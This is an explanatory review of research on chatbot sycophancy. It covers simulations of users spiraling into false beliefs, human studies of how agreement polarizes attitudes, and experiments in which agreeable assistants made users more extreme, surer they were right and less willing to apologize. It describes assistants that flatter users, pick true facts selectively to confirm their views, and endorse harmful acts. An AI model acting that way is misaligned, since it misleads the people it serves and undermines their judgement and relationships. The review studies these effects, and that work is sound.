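Chatbot users have sometimes come to hold outlandish beliefs with great confidence. Eugene Torres, an accountant, used a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model to find out whether agreement could produce such a result in a user who reasons perfectly. Their example is a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe.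 Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, again in proportion to her current belief.
2. The assistant privately collects some facts that bear on the question.
3. It chooses one to report. An impartial reply reports a fact at random and truthfully. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim most supports the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true.
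4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that every reply is impartial.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the share of replies that are sycophantic. The assistant isn't steering the user toward any particular opinion, since its replies change whenever her opinion does.

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, the true answer was that vaccines are safe. Each user started at 50% confidence, and the assistant received two facts per round, each pointing towards the truth with probability 0.6. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the false answer. With these settings, each reply has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so a user must receive twelve more misleading replies than accurate ones to reach that threshold.

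An impartial assistant can mislead a user by chance, but with these settings it did so in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it was 50% at π = 1. At π = 1 the replies contain no information about vaccines, so the user tends to settle on whichever opinion they voice first.

To check that agreement, and not just falsehood, was causing the spirals, Chandra and colleagues also simulated an assistant that made random claims instead of agreeable ones. This assistant caused spirals too, but fewer at every rate above zero, because its errors did not depend on what the user had just said and so did not reinforce her mistakes.

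π is hard to estimate in practice. Chandra and colleagues use a rough range of 50–70%, based on 2025 measurements by Fanous and colleagues of how often leading models gave way to users. Batista and Griffiths cite the same work's finding that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure exactly measures sycophancy as the simulation defines it, which is picking or inventing evidence purely to please the user.

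### How true statements mislead

In a second set of simulations, Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, stopping the assistant from making false claims. For 100 rounds, the assistant could tell the user only true facts, though it could still choose which ones. Most of the facts in the simulated world supported the correct conclusion.

Suppose a user says vaccines are dangerous. An impartial assistant reports a fact that supports her 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic assistant has two facts to choose from, so it can support her unless both point towards safety, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. She therefore hears support for her false view 64% of the time.

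| The user's stated opinion | Impartial assistant supports the false view | Truthful sycophant supports it | Sycophant that may lie supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false view | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| The true view | 40% | 16% | 0% |

Each reply moves her odds by the same factor in one direction or the other, so what counts is which kind she hears more often. At 40% she drifts towards the truth on average, and at 64% she drifts away from it. For an assistant that is sycophantic only some of the time, a user who voices the false view hears support for it with probability

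$$0.4 + 0.24\pi$$

which exceeds one half once π is above about 0.42.

Users in the model are protected at first because they do not always voice the same view. Someone at 50% voices each view half the time, so even with a fully sycophantic assistant (π = 1) she hears support for the false one 40% of the time, as she would from an impartial source. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the false view, she voices it so often that her confidence in it tends to keep rising. Three more misleading replies than accurate ones take her past that point, from 50% to 77%. On these settings, about 15% of conversations with a fully sycophantic but truthful assistant end in a spiral, far fewer than the 50% with one that lies but far more than with an impartial one.

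Chandra and colleagues found a significant increase in spirals even at π = 0.1, well below the rate at which the drift can reverse. With a weakly sycophantic assistant, the average user still moves toward the truth, but users recover more slowly from an unlucky start, so a few more of them reach 99% confidence in a false claim before the evidence corrects them.

Chandra and colleagues chose two facts per round for convenience, which understates how often a truthful assistant could support a false view. With five facts to choose from, it could find a true one that supports the false view 92% of the time, and with ten, more than 99% of the time. A language model trained on much of what people have written about vaccines, or about leaving a job, has many facts to choose from. But in practice some facts matter more than others, and a user may notice that the ones she hears are minor, which would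 limit the effect.

Research from before chatbots had shown that selective reporting of real results is enough to mislead a rational audience. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) modelled the tobacco industry's practice of publicizing genuine research that suited it. In the simulations, scientists test whether a new treatment is better than an old one, and policy makers update by Bayes' rule on the results they hear. A propagandist passes on all the real results that favour the worse treatment, and only those. The scientists often settle on the better treatment while the policy makers become nearly certain that the worse one is better.

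A sycophant doesn't steer people toward a chosen conclusion as a propagandist does, but both select evidence in the same way, so the conditions that Weatherall and colleagues identified probably apply to sycophants too. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists directly, when the difference between the treatments was large, and when each study collected more data. Many small studies gave the propagandist more stray results to use. By analogy, an agreeable assistant should do the most damage to someone who has few other sources, on questions where the evidence is mixed and comes in small pieces, such as whether to start a business, rather than on questions of arithmetic.

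Weatherall and colleagues also tested balanced reporting by replacing the propagandist with a journalist who, in the name of fairness, reported one result for each side in every round. Policy makers then accepted the better treatment more slowly than the evidence justified. In the business example, a user who always hears one encouraging point and one discouraging point of equal strength stays at 60% however bad her plan is, because the two points cancel out.

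### Users who know about sycophancy

The users so far have trusted the assistant completely. Chandra and colleagues also simulated warned users, who know that the assistant may be sycophantic but not how often. These users start by treating every value of π as equally likely and revise their view of the assistant along with their view of vaccines, so they learn to discount an assistant that supports whatever they say.

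Warnings helped a great deal. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the vertical scale of the chart for warned users stops at 1.5%, compared with 60% for unwarned ones. But spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial assistant when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.6 they became rarer again, because constant agreement is easy to spot. Users who spotted it concluded that the assistant was useless as a source, so their confidence stayed near 50% and they did not learn the truth about vaccines.

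Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who faces a rational judge. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can design an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each implicated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Under Bayes' rule, the judge's estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30% across all defendants, but the prosecutor can still influence how those estimates vary from case to case.

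The comparison explains how an informed user can still be swayed, but it also suggests a limit. If a user starts at 50% and understands her source correctly, her chance of becoming 99% sure of something false is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. The small numbers for warned users therefore follow largely from the assumption that they understand the assistant correctly. Real users who have read a warning may know that chatbots flatter people without knowing how their own chatbot selects facts.

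When the remedies were combined, warned users spiralled less often with a truthful assistant than unwarned users did, but a truthful sycophant misled warned users more often than a lying one did. Chandra and colleagues think this is because sycophancy is harder to detect when the assistant only selects which truths to tell. The figures above support this. A fully sycophantic assistant that lies agrees with an undecided user every time, while a truthful one agrees 74% of the time and an impartial one 50%. A user needs many more rounds to tell 74% from 50% than to notice that an assistant never disagrees.

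Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people can be expected to resist the assistant's influence. The limit holds for people who trust the assistant as much as the simulated user does but reason less well. However, a stubborn person who gives the assistant little weight is safer than the ideal user, despite being less rational. The simulated rates of delusion depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily, so the rates are not estimates of how many real users will develop delusions.

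Evidence from real conversations is consistent with part of the mechanism. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined about 390,000 messages from conversations in which users had developed delusions, many of them about the chatbot being sentient. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influences the other fitted the messages significantly better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. But with so many messages, even a weak influence would be detectable, and a better fit doesn't prove that the chatbot's replies caused what the user wrote next. Conversations with users who have developed delusions also provide little evidence about ordinary use.

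### From beliefs to preferences

The models apply most directly to a preference that depends on what will happen. The user in the earlier example scores a successful business at 100, a failed one at 0 and her present job at 40. She gives the business a 45% chance of success, so she prefers leaving by 5 points. Five encouraging considerations, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise that chance to 86% and strengthen her preference for leaving to 46 points. A second user with the same values gives the business a 35% chance, so he prefers staying by 5 points. Five discouraging considerations would lower his estimate to below 7% and strengthen his preference for staying to 33 points.

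In practice, people can become surer without becoming more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to an ordinary assistant raised participants' confidence that they had made the best decision for themselves, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 in tasks that depended on personal preference. Yet after the same conversations, people with opposite leanings made more similar choices. This doesn't contradict either model, because confidence in a decision is a different measure from confidence in a belief about the world. But it makes a rise in confidence poor evidence that someone's ranking of the options has become more fixed.

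Some questions that look like matters of taste are predictions. For example, the user could find out whether she would enjoy working for herself by trying it for a year or so. The models can apply to such questions, but most of the assistant's relevant information comes from her. If the assistant tells her that she clearly thrives on independence because she wrote as much ten minutes earlier, and she takes this as a second opinion, she counts her own evidence twice. Users make the same mistake in the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues described.

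These models are harder to apply to how much security ought to matter to her. Someone who thinks values can be mistaken might treat this as another hypothesis, but there is no agreed way to say how probable a piece of evidence would be if security mattered more, and so no agreed likelihood ratio either. The models fit a preference for green logos over blue ones even less well, because it predicts nothing and no fact could show it to be wrong. If an assistant's agreement makes her like green more than before, these models do not explain why.

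## How agreement can strengthen a preference without new information

After talking to an assistant, a user may be keener to leave her job even if she has learned nothing new about it or her business. Psychologists have studied several ways this could happen, and some of them apply to tastes as well as beliefs. A person's view can grow stronger when she thinks about it, states it repeatedly, hears someone else use her arguments or learns that someone agrees. Most of this research predates chatbots, and most of it measured attitudes in a single session rather than lasting preferences.

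### Thinking and speaking

Thinking about something can be enough to make an attitude towards it more extreme. In a 1973 experiment by Sadler and Tesser, some participants had time to think about a likeable or dislikeable partner, while the experimenters distracted the rest. Those who had time to think developed more polarized attitudes towards the partner. In 1975, Tesser and Conlee reported that polarization became more likely the longer people thought. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, recount Tesser's explanation that thinking brings people's views of a thing's features into line with their overall verdict on it. A user who leans towards leaving her job might dwell on the dull meetings and gradually give less weight to the colleagues she likes.

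An assistant could set this off without agreeing with her, simply by inviting her to elaborate, for instance by asking what she would enjoy about running her own business. To find out what agreement adds, a researcher would need a comparison group that spends the same time thinking about the decision alone. The control group in the gun-control experiment by Rathje and colleagues, which chatted about pets, is closer to Sadler and Tesser's distraction condition. A researcher who compared an agreeable assistant with that group would attribute any effects of the users' own thinking to agreement.

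Downing and colleagues suspected that stating a view has a similar effect. They asked 150 students about 15 issues, such as abortion rights and nuclear power, raising some issues once and others up to five times. The students then rated the issues on a 29-point scale. Those who had earlier chosen between two words, such as "good" and "bad", gave more extreme ratings to the issues they had been asked about more often. Repetition made no difference for students who had earlier answered on nine-point scales, though the contrast between the two groups fell short of statistical significance. The nine-point version repeated a 1984 experiment by Powell and Fazio, who had also found no effect on how extreme the answers were. Downing and colleagues think that people remember roughly which number they chose and stick to it.

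A choice between two words also forces undecided people to take a side, which could have produced the effect by itself. So in a second experiment, 61 students said aloud how they felt about some of the issues, and were told that a neutral answer was fine. Their final ratings could be at most 14 points from the midpoint of the scale. The average distance was 8.0 for issues they had not spoken about, 7.8 after one statement, 8.2 after three and 9.1 after five.

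Perhaps only the ratings changed. In *Real or Artifact?*, a thesis on repeated expression, Norris (2011) considers whether people who have become more confident simply pick a number further along an ambiguous scale. Downing and colleagues had considered a related idea, that people infer how strongly they hold an answer from how easily it comes to mind. The students in their study answered faster on issues they had answered before, but the data only partly supported this explanation. If something like it is right, the user might go from 60% to 66% because the question has become easier to answer, with no change in how much she wants to leave.

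People often state a view several times in a long chat as they explain the background, answer follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings. They use their own words, as in the second experiment. An assistant could encourage this repetition by asking the user again and again how she feels about her job now. A study of the assistant's effect should therefore compare its users with people who write out their view equally often and get no reply.

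### Hearing one's own arguments from someone else

When like-minded people discuss an issue, they usually end up with more extreme views than they started with. The standard explanations are that they hear new arguments for their own side and discover that others agree with them more than they had thought. But people in a discussion also talk, and in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) set out to separate the effect of talking from that of listening.

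In one experiment, researchers put 140 students into groups of four who agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs for a minute at a time, and each spoke for up to 30 seconds without interruption. A fixed schedule kept the number of times a student spoke about an issue almost unrelated to the number of times they heard about it. Each additional time a student spoke about an issue moved their final attitude 0.09 points further from the middle of a 29-point scale. Each additional time they heard about it moved their attitude by 0.05 points, which could be due to chance.

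Brauer and colleagues then chose 16 groups in which speaking had had an especially strong or weak effect and studied their recordings. The effect was stronger in groups whose members used each other's arguments, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation remained fairly strong after the researchers allowed for the quality of the arguments. They had not predicted this link, so they ran a second experiment to test it.

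This time, 138 students talked in groups of three for 16 minutes. In half of the groups, the researchers privately told one member to use the others' arguments as much as possible and credit them. In the other half, they told that member to avoid the others' arguments and even remarks such as "Good point!". Each statement a student made moved their attitude 0.44 points further from the middle when a partner reused arguments, compared with 0.14 in the other groups. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded one group, whose members had almost nothing to say about any of the issues.

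This is the closest human parallel to mirroring. An assistant would do the same if it took the user's complaint that her job is going nowhere, put it in better words and used it as a reason. It might write that she has outgrown a role with no path forward, which tells her nothing she didn't say.

But the experiment doesn't show that mirroring makes people more extreme overall. Attitudes became slightly more extreme across all the groups, from an average distance of 8.4 to 8.9, and the increase was not reliably larger where a partner reused arguments. The groups differed in how closely a student's shift depended on how much she had spoken. The comparison partner was also oddly unresponsive, which Brauer and colleagues acknowledge may have weakened the usual effect of speaking. If so, an assistant that restates a user's points might have no more effect than any attentive listener. A researcher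 could test this by comparing such an assistant with one that shows understanding, perhaps by asking a relevant question, but doesn't repeat the user's arguments.

Brauer and colleagues suggest three reasons why repetition could matter. An argument may be more vivid and easier to remember when it comes from someone else. The person who first made it may feel responsible for it once someone else has adopted it. Or she may conclude that it must be a good argument, which is the explanation they favour. An assistant could make an argument more vivid as well as a person could. But the second explanation would apply only if the user cared about having influenced the assistant, and the third only if she respected its judgement.

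### Learning that someone agrees

Agreement can also strengthen a view when the other person doesn't repeat any arguments. *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (Baron et al., 1996) reports four studies of this. In the first, college women rated how attractive they found other people. Their ratings became more extreme after someone agreed with them and less extreme after someone disagreed. In the second, dental patients gave more extreme ratings of a dental chair's comfort if other patients or the dentist agreed with them. These judgements are much closer to a preference, such as liking green logos, than to a forecast, such as whether a business will survive.

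The third study measured a choice with real consequences, how much people gave to charity. They gave more after hearing their position corroborated, and were more confident in their opinions. The fourth study measured attraction again and varied how long participants looked at what they were rating. Corroboration affected confidence more after a brief look, but its effect on the ratings didn't depend on viewing time. A statistical analysis suggested that corroboration makes people more confident, which then makes their ratings more extreme, but this kind of analysis can't rule out that both changes had a common cause.

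If another patient has sat in the same chair and found it comfortable, her agreement is evidence about the chair. An assistant that would have agreed with either opinion provides no such evidence, but the user may respond as if it did. This mistake could strengthen a taste as well as a belief. To isolate the effect, a researcher could have two assistants restate the user's view in the same words, with only one adding that it agrees. A balanced assistant would be a poor comparison because it also gives reasons for the opposing view.

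The number of people who seem to agree may matter too. Weaver (2007) suggested that hearing one person give the same opinion three times may create a false impression of wider support. In the first experiment by Brauer and colleagues, however, hearing from one more person moved attitudes by 0.21 points, which narrowly missed significance, while hearing an opinion more often had no reliable effect. If an assistant counts as one person, hearing it agree a fifth time may add little. But the assistant could suggest that more people agree by telling the user that many founders felt trapped before they left their jobs.

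Agreement and repetition also seem to affect different parts of certainty. *Unpacking Attitude Certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) distinguishes clarity, how sure people are of what their attitude is, from correctness, how sure they are that it is right. In the experiments, expressing an attitude repeatedly affected clarity, and feedback about how many others shared it affected correctness. Attitudes became more resistant to opposing messages as either clarity or correctness increased.

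A good paraphrase might therefore help the user recognize what she feels about her job without making her any surer that she ought to leave. Telling her that most people in her position would leave might make her surer without helping her recognize what she feels. Greater clarity could still make her less responsive to a later argument for staying, even though helping people understand what they want is part of what a good adviser does. A researcher who asks only how certain she is cannot tell whether an assistant has clarified her view or endorsed it.

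### Speaking to suit the listener

People sometimes adjust what they say to a listener's opinion and later come to believe it. Higgins and Rholes demonstrated this in 1978. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the method. Participants read an ambiguous account of a man's behaviour, learned that their listener liked or disliked him, and wrote a description meant to help the listener identify him. They slanted the description to suit the listener, and their own memory of the original account later leaned the same way, even when they first tried to recall it two weeks later. The effect disappeared when participants expected to write a description but never did.

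Echterhoff and colleagues repeated the procedure with 65 students in Cologne, who described a man called Michael to a listener called Armin. Coders scored the tone of each description from −5 to +5. The average was +1.0 when Armin supposedly liked Michael and about −0.9 when he supposedly didn't. Ten minutes later, the students learned whether Armin had recognized Michael from their description, and then tried to recall the original account.

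| What the students learned | Recall when Armin liked Michael | Recall when Armin disliked Michael |
|---|---|---|
| Armin recognized Michael | +0.84 | −0.63 |
| Armin did not recognize Michael | +0.16 | 0.00 |

Students in both rows slanted their descriptions to a similar degree, but their memory was biased only when the listener seemed to understand. In a further experiment, the bias appeared when the listener belonged to the students' own group but not when he was an outsider, and it depended on how much they trusted his judgement of people. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) therefore prefer the name "sharing-is-believing", and Pinelli (2022) treats the sense of sharing a view with the listener as necessary for the bias.

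Later studies have also found the basic effect. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) reports it in China, both online and face to face. The bias was greater online when the listener's attitude was negative and face to face when it was positive.

In these experiments the speaker adapts to the listener, whereas an agreeable assistant adapts to the user. The participants also had no opinion of Michael beforehand, while the user already leans towards leaving her job. For the same effect to occur, the assistant would first have to reveal an attitude, perhaps by remarking that her workplace sounds stifling. She might then describe her manager more harshly than she otherwise would, and the assistant might reply that it can picture him exactly. If she later remembers an ambiguous comment of his as an insult, her job will look worse to her, although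 it has not changed.

To test this, a researcher would randomly vary which attitude the assistant reveals before the user describes her job, and whether the assistant then seems to understand her. To check the user's memory, the researcher would also need a record of the facts as the user first knew them, or an account of a job written for the experiment.

### From human partners to assistants

None of these findings automatically applies to AI. Thinking and speaking happen in the user, so they should have much the same effect whether a person or an AI prompts them. The influence of an argument also seems to depend little on who makes it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. But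 that experiment tested arguments against what people believed. The effect of agreement may depend much more on who is agreeing, and an assistant has never sat in a dental chair or worked for a bad manager.

Du and colleagues cite studies in which flattery from a computer pleased people and improved their opinion of it, even when they recognized that the flattery was insincere. But liking a flatterer is different from becoming surer of a view. Eder and colleagues reported that assistants that agreed were rated higher for competence and trust, which might make their agreement count as validation, but these assistants also changed opinions less. Someone who regards an assistant as a tool may also respond to it as the Cologne students responded to an outsider.

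Some recent chatbot experiments suggest that approval matters less than the human studies imply. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, not validation, changed attitudes. In an experiment with spoken conversations, sycophancy was unrelated to opinion change.

### Measuring what agreement adds

A single experiment could separate most of these influences. Suppose a researcher recruits people who are 60% inclined to leave their jobs and randomly assigns each person one of six ten-minute tasks. Each task after the first adds one element to the task before it. The results in the last column are invented.

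| Task | What it adds | Average inclination to leave afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with an assistant about pets | Nothing related to the decision | 60% |
| Think about the decision alone | Thought | 62% |
| Write down their view several times, with no reply | Expression | 64% |
| Write to an assistant that restates their points without endorsing them | Repetition by a partner | 67% |
| Write to an assistant that also says it agrees | Corroboration | 70% |
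| Write to an assistant that also supplies new reasons for leaving | New information | 76% |

Comparing the last task with the first would give an effect of 16 points, but only three come from the assistant saying it agrees. Another three come from restating what users said, six from new reasons, and four from users' own thinking and writing.

The differences might change if the researcher combined the ingredients differently. In the second experiment by Brauer and colleagues, a partner's repetition mattered more for people who had spoken more, so an agreeing assistant might have little effect on someone who types one short question. The researcher would also need to give an agreeing assistant to people who lean towards staying. If she tested only people who lean towards leaving, an increase could mean that thinking about the decision makes leaving look better to everyone. She should also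 ask everyone again a week later, because the studies by Downing, Brauer and their colleagues measured attitudes in the same session and don't show how long an extra point of extremity lasts.

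## Experiments in which agreeable assistants hardened users' views

Three teams of researchers have randomly assigned people to an agreeable assistant and found that it changed them in some way. One team measured political attitudes, another asked people to judge their part in a quarrel, and the third followed people through three weeks of personal advice. The effects on users' views were largest when researchers compared the agreeable assistant with one that pushed back. The team that compared it with a balanced assistant found no difference on most measures of users' views.

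### Political attitudes after one conversation

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hedrih describes four groups. The first discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate and affirm their views, the second with one instructed to question those views and open people up to other perspectives, and the third with one given no such instructions. The fourth, a control group, talked about pets. Everyone rated their attitude and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated this with the newer GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

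The sycophantic chatbots made users' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbots raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable ones lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group.

These changes are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, a supporter of gun control who started at 70 would end at about 73 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot, and an opponent who started at 30 would end at about 27. Neither would change sides, but the distance between them would grow from 40 points to about 45. The disagreeable chatbot would reduce it to about 35.

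Most people use chatbots without instructions to agree or disagree, so the default version matters most for everyday use. Rathje and colleagues predicted that it would also make attitudes more extreme, but its effect was not statistically significant. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the results on the four issues as showing no effect of standard models, and say the more explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable versions changed attitudes only "sometimes". These results don't show that default assistants are harmless on every topic, because a default model might present both sides of the abortion debate and still readily agree with a user's personal plans.

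The default group also helps separate the effect of agreement from that of thinking about the issue, which the pet group cannot do. People with the default chatbot thought about gun control too, but their attitudes did not become reliably more extreme. Thinking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect of the sycophantic chatbot. It could still explain some of it, because the default chatbot may have raised counterarguments that offset the effect of thinking. The experiment could detect a change of 2.68 points, but it may also have missed a one-point change caused by thinking.

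Talking about politics with sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Participants viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. The simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model make the same mistake when they treat replies chosen to suit them as impartial. Users who make this mistake have little reason to discount what the assistant tells them.

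### Facts and validation

A sycophantic chatbot can both tell a user that she is right and supply facts that support her. To separate the effects of validation and facts, Rathje and colleagues ran a third experiment with 1,183 people and three models, GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Some of the chatbots gave facts as they agreed or disagreed with the user, while the others only validated her or disagreed.

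When the chatbot gave facts, people who talked to an agreeing version ended with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one. Iyer reports that when the chatbot gave no facts, whether it agreed made no difference to how extreme their attitudes were. Validation did affect how much people enjoyed the conversation.

For the user thinking of leaving her job, this suggests that four true reasons to leave would affect her more than hearing that her plan is brave. The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths supports this, since selected examples made people surer of wrong guesses. The older studies of corroboration don't fit as well, because people in them became more extreme after someone only agreed with them. The results may differ because most people have already heard many others share their view of abortion or gun control, so one more person agreeing adds little.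 The user may not have told anyone else about her business, so an assistant's approval could affect her more.

The test also doesn't show how much of the difference came from agreement. If supportive facts raised extremity by one point and opposing facts lowered it by five, the two groups would differ by six points, just as they would if each kind of fact had moved attitudes by three. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to compare each group with people who heard no facts about the issue.

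Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after the conversation. Their work had not gone through peer review when Hedrih described it in January 2026.

### How often models endorse what a user has done

In a paper published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues studied a more personal kind of agreement. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse users' actions. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and seven open-weight models. The researchers gave the models 11,587 prompts of three kinds: general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature.

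The researchers report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents this as a relative increase. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the general advice cases, so a relative increase of 49% would mean the models did so in about 58%.

The 49% figure almost certainly means percentage points. In their chart, Cheng and colleagues label each model's result with its difference from the human baseline, which is 39% for general advice and 0% for the Reddit posts, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. On general advice the average difference was 48 points, so the models endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed the user in 47%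 of the cases involving harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which may be the source of the 49% figure.

The rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected what the user had done. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general advice questions took an explicit position, so an 87% rate does not mean that 87% of all replies were endorsements. The Reddit figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. Cheng and colleagues report that their results hold when they use online crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline instead.

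### Being in the right

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum. The forum had ruled against the person in each case, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The model either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

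Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The table gives the difference in ratings between the sycophantic and disapproving conditions.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 points (62% higher) | −1.34 points (28% lower) |
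| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43% higher) | −1.04 points (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25% higher) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people who were there could compare the assistant's verdict with their own memories. But a full point on a seven-point scale is still a large difference for one conversation.

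Participants also wrote letters to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those in the disapproving condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition. Writing a letter for researchers is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but it doesn't show whether participants would apologize outside the study.

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source roughly 6% to 9% more on measures of competence and integrity, and were about 13% more willing to return with similar questions.

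A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. The result for political attitudes was similar, with the content of the reply mattering more than its friendliness. But in a private quarrel, an assistant has few facts to offer beyond what the user has told it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it can influence the user through what it leaves out. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

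Labelling the reply as coming from an AI or a human made no significant difference to these judgements either, although participants trusted the supposed human more and rated that reply more highly. Telling users that advice comes from a machine may therefore do little to protect them. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

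### Agreement against disapproval

The comparison assistant disapproved of what the user had done, which goes further than challenging the user. The differences in these results may therefore come from one assistant's endorsement, the other's disapproval, or both.

Dividing each published difference in averages by its percentage shows that the sycophantic groups ended at similar levels in all three experiments, between about 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. The disapproving groups varied more, from about 3.3 in the first experiment to 4.2 in the live chats. So the effect was larger in the experiments on imagined conflicts mainly because the disapproving groups ended lower there. This is a rough hint that disapproval caused much of the effect, but people may also simply start out with different views of imagined and real conflicts.

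Comparison groups with no AI and with a balanced assistant would have helped. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. That is another reason to call such an assistant balanced rather than neutral.

It is also unclear how much of the agreement in the live chats was sycophantic, meaning unwarranted. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts, partly so that people's views could change, according to an earlier version of the paper released in October 2025 under the same title, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Some participants were probably in the right. The experiment shows that endorsement and disapproval lead people to different judgements, but nobody checked which was more accurate.

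### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable assistant with a balanced one, and followed people for longer. Their five studies had 3,075 participants and all used a version of GPT-4o. Because language models tend to agree by default, the researchers had the model write each balanced reply without telling it which side to take, then used a second pass to remove any validating language.

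Before the long study, the researchers asked what people want from an adviser. People valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths more when these came from someone close to them than from an AI. But after a conversation about a personal problem, they rated the sycophantic assistant well above the balanced one on both counts. In another study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two assistants and then thought about discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. Compared with those who had used the balanced assistant, those who had used the sycophantic one expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them, and felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough.

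The long study randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, balanced or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about topics such as careers, relationships and habits. The researchers chose prompts in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement could do real harm. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations.

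Every week, participants rated on a seven-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from friends and family. People generally still favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic assistant than with the balanced one. This is a standardized effect of 0.19, or about a fifth of the typical spread between individuals. A randomly chosen user of the sycophantic assistant would be more inclined towards AI advice than a randomly chosen user of the balanced one about 55% of the time.

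The difference appeared early and persisted through the three weeks, so it doesn't seem to have built up gradually. People did report feeling better understood by the assistant as time went on. A statistical analysis suggested that feeling understood, but not greater certainty, accounted for much of the shift towards AI advice. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood, so this analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison between assistants.

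People who used the sycophantic assistant were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than the balanced group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues think that when an assistant is readily understanding, people judge their friends by a higher standard. They preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. The comparison also can't show whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the balanced one raised it.

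### Where agreement made no difference

Of the long study's four primary outcomes, only the shift in where people would seek advice differed between the sycophantic and balanced groups. The groups did not differ in intellectual humility, how well people felt other humans understood them, or whether they rated themselves above the average person. The standardized effect on humility was 0.01, which is practically zero.

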